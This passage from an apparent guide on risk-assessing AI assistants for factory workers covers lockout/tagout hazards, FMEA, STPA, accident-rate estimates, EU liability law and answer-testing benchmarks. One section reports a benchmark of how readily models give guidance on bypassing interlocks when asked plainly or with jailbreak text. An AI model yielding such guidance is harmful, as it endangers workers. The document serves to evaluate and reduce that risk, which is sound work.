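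### Sorting questions by the harm a wrong answer could do

An assistant may answer thousands of different questions, too many to assess one by one, so the assessor can sort them by the worst plausible result of a wrong answer.

| Class | Example | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Where do I record a fault? | A few lost minutes |
| Product or equipment | How hot should the label glue be? | A spoiled batch or a damaged machine |
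| Possible injury | How do I clear a jammed canister? | A crushed hand |
| Depends on the machine's current state | Can I open the pump now? | Caustic liquid in the face |

The last class is separate because somebody has to look at the pump or read its pressure before anyone can answer.

Sorting questions by the action they lead to is safer than sorting them by their wording. "What does error code 33 mean?" looks like a request for information, but the next question will probably be how to clear the fault. "How do I stop this leak?" could concern water or caustic detergent. If the assessor can't tell, the question belongs in the more dangerous class.

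Before it buys an assistant, a factory can spend a few weeks recording the questions operators ask technicians and shift leads. This will miss rare jobs, which are often the dangerous ones. The factory's list of written lockout procedures helps fill the gap, because every job on it belongs at least in the "possible injury" class.

### What can fail, and who would notice

In *failure mode and effects analysis*, the assessor goes through a system part by part and records how each part can fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. Many companies score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. For an assistant, some rows might look like this, with invented scores:

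| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds a seal procedure without its first step | Technician opens a pump under pressure | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Language model | Invents a glue temperature | Labels fall off a batch | 3 | 5 | 6 | 90 |
| Speech recognition | Writes "line 3" instead of "line 2" | Technician follows the procedure for another pump | 7 | 4 | 3 | 84 |
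| Knowledge base | Contains an instruction that names a removed valve | Technician loses time looking for it | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 |

The detection column is especially useful for assessing an assistant. The missing first step scores an 8 because the source passage lacks it too, while the wrong line number scores a 3 because the technician can see it on the screen.

Multiplying the scores ranks the loose labels above the wrong pump, even though the wrong pump could injure someone, because a frequent nuisance can score higher than a rare injury. In 2019 the car industry's handbook replaced this method with a ranking that gives severity more weight, and a factory assessing an assistant should use that kind of ranking too.

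The method is used to find parts that fail, so it can also miss dangers that arise when every part works. Changing the scoring cannot fix this. For example, the assistant might give a complete and correct lockout procedure to an operator who has no lockout training. Because the search, the documents and the language model all worked as designed, this danger may never be listed in the table.

### Unsafe instructions and missing feedback

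*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, can find such cases because it treats an accident as a failure of control, whether or not any part is broken. The assessor first lists the injuries and losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. In the diagram for the filling machine, the safety department approves the documents, the assistant instructs the operator, and the operator controls the machine.

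The assessor then considers four ways an instruction can be unsafe and looks for the causes. Often, one cause is that someone lacked information.

| How the instruction is unsafe | Example | What the assistant lacks |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The answer leaves out releasing the compressed air | A pressure reading |
| It is dangerous in this situation | An untrained operator gets a lockout procedure | The operator's training record |
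| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | "Open the housing" comes before "close the valves" | Confirmation of each completed step |
| It ends too soon or continues too long | The answer ends with the repair and omits the check that everyone is clear | Knowledge of who else is at the line |

A colleague standing at the machine would have most of this information without asking, but the assistant usually has only what the operator types.

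Information may also fail to reach the safety department. If nobody is injured following the four-step answer, the department never learns that a step was missing, and the next operator who asks gets the same answer. The diagram shows this gap, since no arrow leads back from the operator to the people who approve the documents.

STPA can be applied to an assistant even though a worker is free to ignore it, because the method treats the worker as a controller too, one whose beliefs about the machine may be false. The operator at the filling machine believes that stopping the motor has made the machine safe, so the assessor would ask what could have corrected that belief in time. A pressure gauge beside the guard door is one possible answer.

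STPA takes more time than filling in a table of failures, and it does not estimate how often an accident will happen.

### Estimating how often someone gets hurt

The chemical industry assesses risk with *layer of protection analysis*. The method multiplies the frequency of the event that starts the trouble by each barrier's probability of failing when needed (Wen, 2023, *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*). The following example applies it to an assistant, using illustrative figures. *Hazardous energy* means anything that lockout/tagout controls, such as electricity or compressed air. A *safety-critical step* is one whose omission or alteration can injure someone.

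| Stage | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workers ask questions | 200 a day | 200 a day |
| The question concerns hazardous energy | 5% | 10 a day |
| The answer omits a safety-critical step | 2% | 0.2 a day |
| The worker follows it unchecked | 50% | 0.1 a day |
| The other barriers fail | 1% | 0.001 a day |
| The factory runs all year | 300 days | 0.3 a year |

That is one accident every three years and four months. Few managers would accept that rate, although an assistant that answers 98 percent of its most dangerous questions correctly may sound impressive.

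The weakest assumption is that the other barriers fail only 1 percent of the time. Wen lists 1 percent as a typical error rate for a trained person who is not under stress, and 10 percent for operators responding to alarms. If the workers who follow the faulty answer also do not know lockout/tagout, 10 percent may be closer, which would raise the result to 3 accidents a year.

A factory that measured how often its barriers fail could still use the wrong figure. If one worker in ten does not know lockout/tagout, and the barriers fail 10 percent of the time for these workers and almost never for the others, the average failure rate is about 1 percent. But the relevant rate may be 10 percent, because the workers who follow a faulty answer may all be ones who do not know lockout/tagout.

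Layer of protection analysis counts only barriers that are independent of each other and of the initiating event. An interlock usually qualifies, but lockout/tagout does not if the worker relies on the assistant to mention it.

#### Missing data

A new assistant has no record from which to take these figures. In the experiments on reliance, the share of people who followed wrong advice ranged from 4.5 to 74 percent. If the barriers still fail 1 percent of the time, that range gives 0.03 to 0.44 accidents a year. Data on human error are also scarce, and Wen notes a lack of quantitative analysis outside the nuclear industry. The most detailed method in Wen's paper, from the American nuclear regulator, adjusts error rates for 20 influences, including training, fatigue and time pressure, all of which would raise the error rate of a novice working alone at 3 a.m.

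The calculation is still useful for comparing measures. Under these assumptions, a valve that vents the cylinder would prevent 2.7 accidents a year if it reduced barrier failures from 10 percent to 1 percent. Halving the number of faulty answers would prevent 1.5.

The risk estimate also shows what a factory should count once the assistant is in use. With the original figures, the assistant gives 60 faulty answers a year and workers follow 30 of them, which leads to 0.3 accidents a year on average. A factory that waits for injuries could learn nothing for three years, while one that reviews answers about hazardous energy could find a problem within a week or two.

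A fair assessment also needs an estimate of the risk without the assistant. In the example, a faulty answer leads workers to omit a safety-critical step in 1 percent of the hazardous jobs. If workers without the assistant would omit such a step in 3 percent of those jobs, and good answers prevented all of these omissions, the assistant would cut accidents by two thirds. Few factories are likely to know how often their workers omit such steps without an assistant.

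#### Updates

All the figures apply to only one version of the assistant. A supplier may replace the language model overnight, and the factory may change the documents, the prompt or the length of the passages. After an update, the assistant can give better answers on average but omit more lockout steps. Ordinary users would then notice an improvement, although the accident rate would go up.

Workers' behaviour can also change when the model does. If a new model cuts omissions from 2 to 1 percent, but workers respond by following every answer instead of half of them, there will still be 0.3 accidents a year. A factory should therefore agree with its supplier that the model will not change without notice, and repeat the relevant part of the assessment each time the model changes.

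### When a language model writes the assessment

All this work takes expert time, so factory managers may want a language model to do it. Iyenghar tested this with the free version of ChatGPT, which ran a model well behind the current ones. The test covered motorised gates, driverless transport vehicles, weaving machines and printing presses. ChatGPT listed the hazards and proposed a required performance level for the protective functions. Safety experts compared the output with levels from a published German report, wrote feedback and repeated the process until the two matched.

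The paper reports complete agreement in all four cases within two rounds. Agreement was bound to come eventually, because the experts stopped only when the output matched the answer they already had. A factory assessing a new machine has no such answer to check against. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner, and feedback from experts who know the right answer may provide similar cues. The reference answers are also flawed, because for one function of the printing press the paper gives the correct level as c but then cites a product standard that requires d.

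The experts rated the time saved at 4.95 out of 5, and ChatGPT suggested some scenarios that were not in the reference cases. These are good reasons to use it for suggestions, but not to let it decide whether a risk is acceptable.

Language models did worse on their own. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variations in work can combine into an accident. ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive, but neither model considered the system as a whole or followed up on its own earlier output. The second failure is serious in STPA because each step builds on the one before. Newer models may do better, particularly at keeping track of earlier steps.

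*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes how someone reviewing an AI's list of hazards may spend most of the time checking the listed hazards and little time looking for missing ones. The reviewer may also doubt a hazard that the AI did not mention, and managers may allow less time because a draft already exists. A more capable model would not necessarily remove these problems.

Siddique illustrates this with a hypothetical machine that has 100 hazards, of which a person working alone finds 85 and the AI finds 65. If the AI goes first, a person reviewing its draft should be able to find about 30 of the 35 hazards it missed. Siddique assumes that seeing the draft reduces this to 3, for a total of 68. If the person goes first and the AI then looks for gaps, the total is 90.

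The paper notes that nobody has measured these effects in safety engineering, so its totals are illustrations. Its conclusion depends on much weaker assumptions. The AI's draft does harm if the reviewer finds fewer than 20 of the 35 missing hazards. At the rates in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, a reviewer who had never seen the AI miss anything would find 7 of them, and one who had would find about 29. The experiment used a different task, but the comparison suggests that the harm is realistic and that training can prevent it.

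The order would stop mattering if the AI were good enough. Siddique calculates that a draft stops doing harm once it includes 74 out of 100 hazards, but the paper's own formula gives 84, so the AI would have to be almost as good as the person.

Having an engineer review the AI's work at set points does not automatically solve this problem. In *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS describes a tool in which an engineer checks the system description, then the hazards and then the risk scores. Checking in stages makes errors easier to trace than they would be in a single long answer. But the AI still proposes the hazards first, which is the order Siddique warns about. The engineer could write their own list of hazards before seeing the tool's, which would take little extra effort.

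### Who has to assess the risk

The employer has the main legal duty to protect workers, whoever drafts the assessment. In the EU, the 1989 Framework Directive on safety and health at work requires employers to assess the risks to their workers, keep a record of the assessment and consult workers about new technology. The directive covers work equipment generally, though it does not mention AI. Workers must also take reasonable care, but the employer remains responsible.

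American law has no equally general requirement for a written risk assessment. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious injury, and specific rules add further duties. The lockout/tagout rule, for example, requires the employer to provide the procedure and the training, so the employer cannot hand either duty over to a chatbot.

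In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and postponed its requirements for high-risk systems.

| EU rule | Whom it mainly concerns | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Framework Directive | Employers | Now |
| AI Act: training staff to understand AI | Suppliers and employers | Since 2 February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
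| Machinery Regulation | Machine manufacturers | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses, including employment | Suppliers and employers | From 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | Suppliers and employers | From 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

The date for the Machinery Regulation comes from a timeline by AREA (2026), a European association of refrigeration contractors. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and requires manufacturers to assess the risks of their machines. A manufacturer that offers an assistant with a machine must still supply proper instructions. EUROGIP, a French body that follows European work on occupational risks, notes that there are no harmonised standards on AI under the regulation yet, but that the regulation's essential safety requirements still apply.

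#### When an assistant is high-risk

Most factory assistants will probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act. An AI system connected with machinery is high-risk only if it is a regulated product, or a *safety component* of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that category of product before sale. Some metal presses and plastics-moulding machines require this assessment, but an ordinary filling machine does not.

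A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure may endanger people. Under the July amendment, a system intended solely for "user assistance" does not have a safety purpose. A factory assistant could still qualify if its failure may endanger people, even though the amendment seems to exempt it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) show how broadly the term "safety component" could apply. In one example, software that makes a household gas appliance more efficient is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion, even though saving energy is not a safety purpose. The draft counts incorrect output as a failure, provided the danger is more than theoretical.

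By this reasoning, an assistant built into the control panel of a metal press could count as a safety component if it omitted a lockout step. An assistant on a phone that answers questions about every machine in the building is much harder to describe as part of any one machine. The European Commission published the draft in May, before the amendment, so the final version may classify such assistants differently.

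The amendment also moved the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by KAN, a German occupational safety body, calls this change contentious. The Commission still has to write the requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

Under the AI Act, suppliers and employers have one duty that covers assistants that are not high-risk. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although since July they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a sufficient level. This is a weak requirement for a factory, because someone who will clear jams on an assistant's advice needs to know that it can leave out a step, whatever the Act requires.

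### Who answers for an error

An employer that let untrained staff clear jams, or never checked the assistant's answers about lockout, would have difficulty blaming the software. In the Purolea case, the FDA similarly held the company responsible for documents its AI agents had written. In the United States, injured workers normally receive compensation through their employer's insurance without having to prove fault, and in return they usually cannot sue the employer. They may still be able to sue the assistant's supplier, under rules that vary by state.

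In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to bring claims against suppliers. It treats software as a product, and the manufacturer is liable for a defect even without negligence. An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects introduced by its own updates. The directive covers injuries but not damage to property used only for business, so an operator could claim for a crushed hand, but a factory could not claim for a broken filling machine. A factory that develops its own assistant may count as the manufacturer.

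It is uncertain whether a wrong answer makes the software defective. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The article had mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader had followed the advice. A supplier could argue that an answer without a lockout step is bad information of the same kind. The worker could reply that the newspaper merely carried the advice, whereas the assistant is meant to find the right procedure and its search failed. The worker's argument seems stronger, but courts will have to decide.

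The worker will need to show what the assistant wrote, whichever argument succeeds. A factory should therefore store each question and answer, along with the passages the assistant retrieved and the model version. The safety department could also use these records to find faulty answers before anyone is hurt.

These records could also confirm the Delft operators' fear of surveillance if managers used them to judge who asks too many questions. Using them this way could change the assistant's legal status. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a note from the law firm DLA Piper, writes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even when a person makes the final decision. A factory that wants workers to report bad answers has good reason to keep these records out of performance reviews.

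## Testing the answers and the actions they propose

To estimate the accident risk, a factory needs to know how often the assistant leaves out a safety-critical step. It can measure this before workers start relying on the answers. Most published tests of industrial assistants instead measure the average quality of the answers, which can be high even when a few answers are dangerous.

### Half a point for a missing step

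In March 2024, the Delft researchers published an early test in *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools*. They wrote 20 questions, half about manuals and procedures and half about workers' fault reports, and put them to seven language models that are now several generations old. One person scored every answer for factuality, completeness and hallucination. GPT-4 did best on all three.

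Giving half a point for four correct steps out of five is fair if the missing step is minor, such as wiping down the label printer. But an answer that leaves out the lockout is worse than no answer, because a technician who gets no answer will probably ask someone.

This scoring can rank a dangerous assistant above a safe one. Suppose two assistants each get 20 questions about five-step procedures. The first omits the lockout step from two answers but makes no other mistakes, and it scores 19 points for completeness. The second declines two questions and answers the rest perfectly, but it scores 18 because each refusal scores zero.

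The scorer also compared each answer only with the passages the model received. If the search had left out the lockout step, as with the leaking pump, an answer without that step would count as complete and earn the full point.

A better rule is to mark the safety-critical steps in advance and fail any answer that omits or changes one, however good the rest is. Partial credit can hide omissions and contradictions. In *IndustrialKnowEval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade ten other models' answers to open questions. Average scores for three kinds of question ranged from 0.48 to 0.56 with partial credit, but only from 0.06 to 0.22 when an answer had to cover every key point and contradict none. Most key points have nothing to do with safety, so a factory need not be this strict about every question, but it should know which scoring method is behind the number a supplier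 quotes.

### What current tests measure

Singh, Hamilton and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot*, tested an assistant built for safety training. Its knowledge base holds OSHA rules, including the one on lockout/tagout, along with government safety alerts and the manuals for three machines: a manual milling machine, a computer-controlled lathe and a robot arm that works alongside people. The researchers wrote 153 questions with reference answers, and safety professionals or other researchers checked them.

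They then ran the test on only the 60 questions about the robot, arguing that the other machines would add little. That argument is doubtful, because an assistant that searches one manual well may search another badly. They compared 24 configurations, combining six search methods with two small OpenAI models and either three or seven retrieved passages. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong. The best configuration got 86.66 percent right, taking an average of 10.04 seconds and costing an average of half a cent per question.

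That means eight wrong answers out of 60, and the paper does not describe them, though a safety manager would want to know about them first. The sample questions include one about the robot's external connection ports and another about what a pinch hazard is. Leaving out a USB port is harmless, but a wrong explanation of where the arm can trap a hand could lead to an injury, and the test counts each as one error. Singh and colleagues have published their code and questions, so anyone considering such a system can rerun the test and read the failures.

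The 86.66 percent is also uncertain, because with 60 questions the true figure could plausibly lie between 76 and 93 percent. It is probably a little too high, since the researchers used the same questions to pick the best of 24 configurations.

Human experts did not check this figure. Instead, ten or eleven of them (the paper gives both numbers) compared answers from the two best configurations on ten questions and chose the one closer to the reference answer. They preferred the eventual winner 45 times and its rival 29 times, with 36 ties. None of the experts was a front-line operator.

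Singh and colleagues say the chatbot is not meant for emergency stops or for carrying out lockout/tagout, because those cannot wait ten seconds. That is true of an emergency stop, but lockout/tagout takes minutes anyway, so an error rate of 13 percent is a better reason not to use the chatbot for it.

#### Answers that match their sources

*FactoryLLM* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant can combine information from two manuals. The "safe" in its subtitle refers to keeping a factory's data private, not to protecting workers. The researchers wrote 30 questions that each required both manuals, covering a driverless transport vehicle and the software that controls a fleet of them. Three openly available models answered the questions. Language models then judged how well each answer matched the retrieved passages, because there were no human graders or reference answers.

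The three models scored between 0.88 and 0.95 on *groundedness*, which rates the answer as a whole. They scored only 0.62 to 0.72 on *faithfulness*, a stricter measure that checks each claim in the answer, and seven questions averaged below 0.50. If the stricter measure is right, roughly a third of the claims had no support in the passages, which undermines Pulse and colleagues' conclusion that their system effectively prevents hallucination.

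Neither measure would detect a lockout step that the search missed. Roughly half of the retrieved passages were not useful for the question, so poor retrieval is a real possibility.

In *IM-Chat* (2025), a Korean test of an assistant for injection moulding, human experts scored three OpenAI models on 160 tasks, using a ten-point scale for relevance and correctness. Stronger models tended to do better, especially on tasks that required several software tools. But the ten-point scale has the same weakness as the half point, since a nearly perfect answer and one that omits the lockout could both score nine.

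#### What models know without manuals

The largest of these tests, by Wang and colleagues, has 43,282 questions from seven industries, including chemicals, metals and cars. A language model wrote the questions from textbooks, standards and research papers, and specialists reviewed them. The 18 models tested had no documents to search, so the results show how well an assistant can answer from its training alone when its search finds nothing. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol came first with an overall score of 0.83, and the weakest model scored 0.40.

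Every model was weak on specific numbers. GPT-6-sol got 26 percent of the questions about exact values wrong, compared with 4 to 7 percent of the other questions that tested memory. A pressure limit or temperature that appears in an answer but not in the retrieved passages is therefore especially suspect.

At least 12 of the 18 models chose the same wrong option on 6.8 percent of the multiple-choice questions. A factory that uses one language model to check another's answers therefore cannot assume that the two will make mistakes independently.

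Automatic grades are also unreliable as measurements, because they depend on which model does the grading. Wang and colleagues had three language models grade the same open answers. Their main grader gave scores 0.14 higher, on average, than each of the other two. On a sample of 50 answers, the average score from three human experts was lower than that model's and higher than GPT-6-sol's. Changing only the grader could therefore raise a score from 0.70 to 0.84.

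Some errors occur because the question is flawed. Fourteen of the 18 models failed to identify the main threats to safety in underground mines, but the expected answer came from one particular study, and nobody could have worked it out from general knowledge. Someone who knows the machines should read the wrong answers before anyone draws conclusions from the total score.

### Ordinary errors and deliberate misuse

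Tests of whether an assistant correctly answers a technician's question about a leaking pump should be separate from tests of whether it refuses to explain how to run a machine with its guard open. A model that is good at refusing harmful requests can still leave the lockout out of its repair instructions.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how readily models give harmful guidance. The part on industry and infrastructure covers topics such as unsafe control settings and ways around interlocks and alarms. The researchers made each request plainly, then again with a *jailbreak*, text designed to get around a model's safeguards. Another language model judged whether each response was unsafe.

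| Model | Unsafe responses to plain requests | Unsafe responses with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.3% | 21.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.7% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Twelve of the 18 models gave no unsafe response to a plain request. The percentages suggest only about 30 plain requests, so the 20 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be six unsafe responses. It did better with a jailbreak, possibly because the researchers used well-known jailbreak texts that themselves triggered refusals. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table.

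The column for plain requests matters more for most factories, because workers who bypass a guard usually want to keep the line running and are more likely to ask outright than to paste in a jailbreak. But neither column measures how often an honest question gets a wrong answer, and a supplier's quoted score of zero on this test does not show that the assistant's procedures are complete.

### Judging the proposed action

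Even a test with honest questions can miss unsafe advice if it grades only the diagnosis, as Kim's tests on the simulated chemical plant did. In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) propose grading the action an assistant recommends. A test of diagnoses would pass the answer that correctly blames the dirty sensor on the guard door but recommends bypassing it. It would also fail an assistant that cannot identify the fault but gives safe advice, such as leaving the machine off and calling a technician.

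The evaluation has three steps:

1. The assistant receives a scenario with the state of the plant, the alarms, any unreliable sensors, the relevant procedures and its own level of authority.
2. Software converts the response into an *action record*, which lists the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence, any checks, and how to undo the action.
3. A program compares the record with a *plant profile*, a set of rules that engineers have written for that plant, and can also simulate what the action would do.

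The program applies fixed rules, so the same record always gets the same verdict. This avoids the problem that some language models grade more leniently than others.

#### Three levels of authority

The verdict depends partly on what the assistant may do:

- **A0, advisory:** it may explain, set priorities, recommend checks and suggest escalation, but may not give direct instructions to operate the plant.
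- **A1, supervised:** it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve, provided the conditions in the procedure are met.
- **A2, constrained autonomous:** it may propose actions from a fixed list and within set limits.

The assistant's authority can shrink during an incident, for instance when a sensor becomes unreliable, but the assistant cannot expand it by claiming that a stronger action is necessary.

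A factory assistant fits A1 better than A0, even though it never touches the machine, because it can give instructions to operate on the plant, such as "open the housing and remove the seal". A1 relies on a person to approve the action, and on a night shift that person may be the novice who asked the question. A factory that adopts these levels should therefore also decide who is qualified to approve which actions.

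#### Five gates

Each record must pass five gates, numbered T0 to T4. ADMITBench has no profile for a filling machine, but the four-step answer about the jammed canister shows how the gates would work.

| Gate | What it checks | The four-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and readable? | Passes |
| T1 | Is the evidence valid and up to date? | Fails: nobody has read the air pressure |
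| T2 | Does the answer address the hazard that matters? | Fails: it ignores the compressed air |
| T3 | Do the rules and the procedure allow this action here? | Fails: it omits the lockout |
| T4 | Are the physical consequences acceptable? | Fails: the cylinder moves when the canister comes out |

One failure disqualifies an answer, but the report lists every failure because correcting one may leave the others. For T4, the profile sets how far ahead the program must check, so an action cannot pass just because the damage comes later. Telling the operator to leave the guard door shut and call a technician would pass all five gates, even if the assistant had not identified the cause of the jam.

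Two further tiers do not affect whether an answer passes. T5 ranks the acceptable answers by usefulness, for example by how much they disrupt production. T6 records how the program reached its verdict, so that a reviewer can retrace it.

Answers that pass the gates get a total score, in which T1 and T2 count for 15 percent each, T3 for 20, T4 for 30 and T5 for 20. An answer that failed T3 completely but was otherwise perfect would score 0.80 if there were no gates. Because of the gates, it gets no score, so the failure is not obscured by an average. This corrects the fault in the Delft scoring.

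Case D03 shows why authority needs its own check. It concerns a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The assistant does not have the authority to direct the action, so the right answer is to escalate. An instruction fails even if it would have solved the technical problem.

#### What ADMITBench has yet to show

Misra and colleagues have not yet reported how any language model performs on ADMITBench, and no operators took part in their study. The two plants, a cooled chemical reactor and the distillation column, are simulated, and the same team wrote both profiles. Two of the four authors work for the company Refiant, and two are at Imperial College London. The test cases are public, so a supplier could tune an assistant to pass them.

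The biggest weakness is that the verdict depends on the profile. If the engineers who write it forget the compressed air, a dangerous answer could pass every gate. This is a real danger if they work from the same manual as the assistant, because a gap in the manual could cause the same omission in both the profile and the answer. Someone who knows the machine should write the list of required steps while standing in front of it.

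The basic idea is still sound, and a factory can use it without the software. For each hazardous job, the factory needs to list the steps every answer must include, the people who may do the job, and the situations in which the only right answer is to call someone.

### How much a clean test proves

An assistant that sometimes gives dangerous answers can still give none in a test of 20 questions about hazardous jobs. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance is 67 percent when the rate is 2 percent, and about 5 percent when the rate is 14 percent.

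By convention, a test rules out an error rate if that rate would produce such a good result less than 5 percent of the time. Twenty clean answers therefore rule out error rates above about 14 percent, but not lower ones. For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of clean answers gives the approximate limit. The last column below assumes 3,000 questions about hazardous energy a year, as in the earlier risk estimate.

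| Clean answers, no dangerous ones | Highest rate not ruled out | Dangerous answers a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 420 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 150 |
| 300 | 1% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 |

A test the size of the Delft one could not have shown that an assistant was safe, even if every answer had been perfect. A single dangerous answer would raise the number of questions needed to support the limit of 0.1 percent to about 4,700.

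These figures assume that the questions are independent and resemble those workers ask. Thirty wordings for each of 100 procedures make 3,000 questions, but a search that misses a procedure under one wording will often miss it under others. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between wordings, the 3,000 questions give only as much information as about 440 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.7 percent. Wang and colleagues allowed for a similar problem in their statistics by treating questions from the same document as a group.

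An upper limit on the error rate for all workers may not hold for newcomers. If only 300 of the 3,000 test questions use a newcomer's vague wording, the test cannot rule out an error rate of 1 percent for newcomers. A factory should therefore include plenty of vaguely worded questions.

An assistant can also answer the same question differently on different days. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 each question in a set five times, with settings that allow the answers to vary. On about 11 percent of the questions, it was right on some attempts and wrong on others. One correct answer about a lockout is therefore weak evidence that the next worker who asks will also get a correct answer.

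At the speed and price that Singh and colleagues report, generating 3,000 answers would take about eight hours and cost $15, but reading them at two minutes each would take 100 hours. To reduce the reading, software can check each answer against a list of the procedure's required steps and flag those that seem to lack one. People can then read the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. The sample is essential because the software may miss dangerous answers. If it catches only 70 percent of them, 3,000 apparently clean answers support an upper limit of 0.14 percent on the rate of dangerous answers, rather than 0.1 percent.

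Unlike researchers who test assistants in general, a factory has a limited number of machines, so it can test the assistant on every written lockout procedure it has. It then needs a statistical limit only for the many ways workers might ask about each one.

### Supervised trials

Even a large test uses prewritten questions and doesn't measure what workers do with the answers. The Delft researchers called for long-term studies on active production lines. Singh and colleagues plan a study with less experienced users, including new operators, and say future work should measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

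A factory can start with a trial in which nobody acts on the assistant's answers. Workers get help from colleagues as usual while the assistant answers the same questions in the background, and technicians later compare its answers with those the colleagues gave. This tests the assistant on real jargon and half-finished sentences without endangering anyone.

Workers could then see the answers, but an experienced technician would have to approve any step that involves hazardous energy. As with an AI's list of hazards, the technician should decide what to do before reading the assistant's answer.

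A training machine that an instructor has already isolated is the safe place to test whether workers notice wrong answers from the assistant. A worker who follows a wrong answer there can learn from the mistake without getting hurt.

Running the whole trial on the day shift with volunteers would leave out novices who work alone at night, though it would be easiest to supervise. Before the factory lets those novices use the assistant, it should have them try it with a supervisor present.

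A trial will reveal common problems but cannot rule out rare ones. Ten questions about hazards a day would yield 750 answers over 75 working days, and even if none were wrong, the true error rate could still be 0.4 percent. The trial should also include a similar line without the assistant. Otherwise nobody will know whether workers skipped fewer precautions because of the assistant or because a supervisor was watching.

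### Monitoring after introduction

Tong and colleagues argue that safety testing should continue after a system is introduced, instead of being a single audit beforehand. They are mainly concerned with new kinds of attack. In a factory, updates to the model and the documents are at least as good a reason to keep testing.

Reviewing real answers is necessary, but it is a slow way to detect that an update has made the assistant worse. Suppose the assistant omits a safety-critical step in 2 percent of answers about hazardous energy, and an update doubles this to 4 percent. With ten such questions a day, the expected number of faulty answers in 30 working days rises from 6 to 12. If the factory treats 11 or more faulty answers in that time as a warning, it will get a false alarm in about 4 percent of periods when the error rate is still 2 percent. It will also miss the doubling about a third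 of the time, even if someone reviews every answer.

Rerunning the 3,000 test questions would reveal the change overnight, with about 120 faulty answers instead of 60. A factory should therefore repeat its test before each update reaches the workers. It should also withhold some of the questions from the supplier, because an assistant tuned to the questions the supplier has seen may do no better on others.

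The review of real answers is still needed to find problems that nobody thought to test. Each dangerous answer the review finds should become a new test question, in several wordings. Until someone has found the cause, the assistant should refer workers to a technician for questions about that job and any job with a similar manual, because a search that missed the lockout step for one pump may well miss it for a similar pump.

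## Showing sources and prompting workers to check

*Source display* shows the worker the document or passage an answer is based on, so a worker who doubts the answer can check it. It is easy to add to a RAG assistant, which has already retrieved the passages. But it prevents an accident only if the assistant shows the right source and the worker reads it and notices the mistake.

### What the worker can see

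A source display can take several forms, which allow different checks. For the leaking pump, they might look like this:

| Form | What the technician sees | What the technician can check |
|---|---|---|
| List of documents | "Dosing pump manual" | Whether this is a sensible place to look |
| Exact passage | The text of steps 2 to 5 | Whether the answer matches the text |
| Original page | The whole page, with drawings and warnings | Whether the passage left something out |
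| Labels | Pump type, version and approval date | Whether the document fits this pump and is current |

The labels are especially useful because the technician can compare them with the pump's type plate, which is independent of the assistant.

Research systems usually put a reference after each claim, a style that *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, found in 62 percent of studies. It lets readers check claims one at a time, but *Attribution Gradients* (2025) points out that a number or label rarely tells them what evidence the source contains. They have to open the source to see whether it is useful.

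In *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools*, the Delft assistant shows its answer at the top of the screen and the source passages themselves at the bottom. It also gives separate answers from manuals and operators' reports, so a worker can tell an approved instruction from a colleague's trick. One participant called the list of documents "excellent" and another asked to open the full instructions as PDFs, though both were managers rather than operators.

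*Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (Kapoor, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) describes two assistants built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The Composites Guide answers questions about materials such as carbon-fibre plastics and can name researchers and companies to contact. The Equipment Assistant draws its answers from literature and manuals, including those for an injection moulding machine and a thermoformer, which shapes heated plastic sheet.

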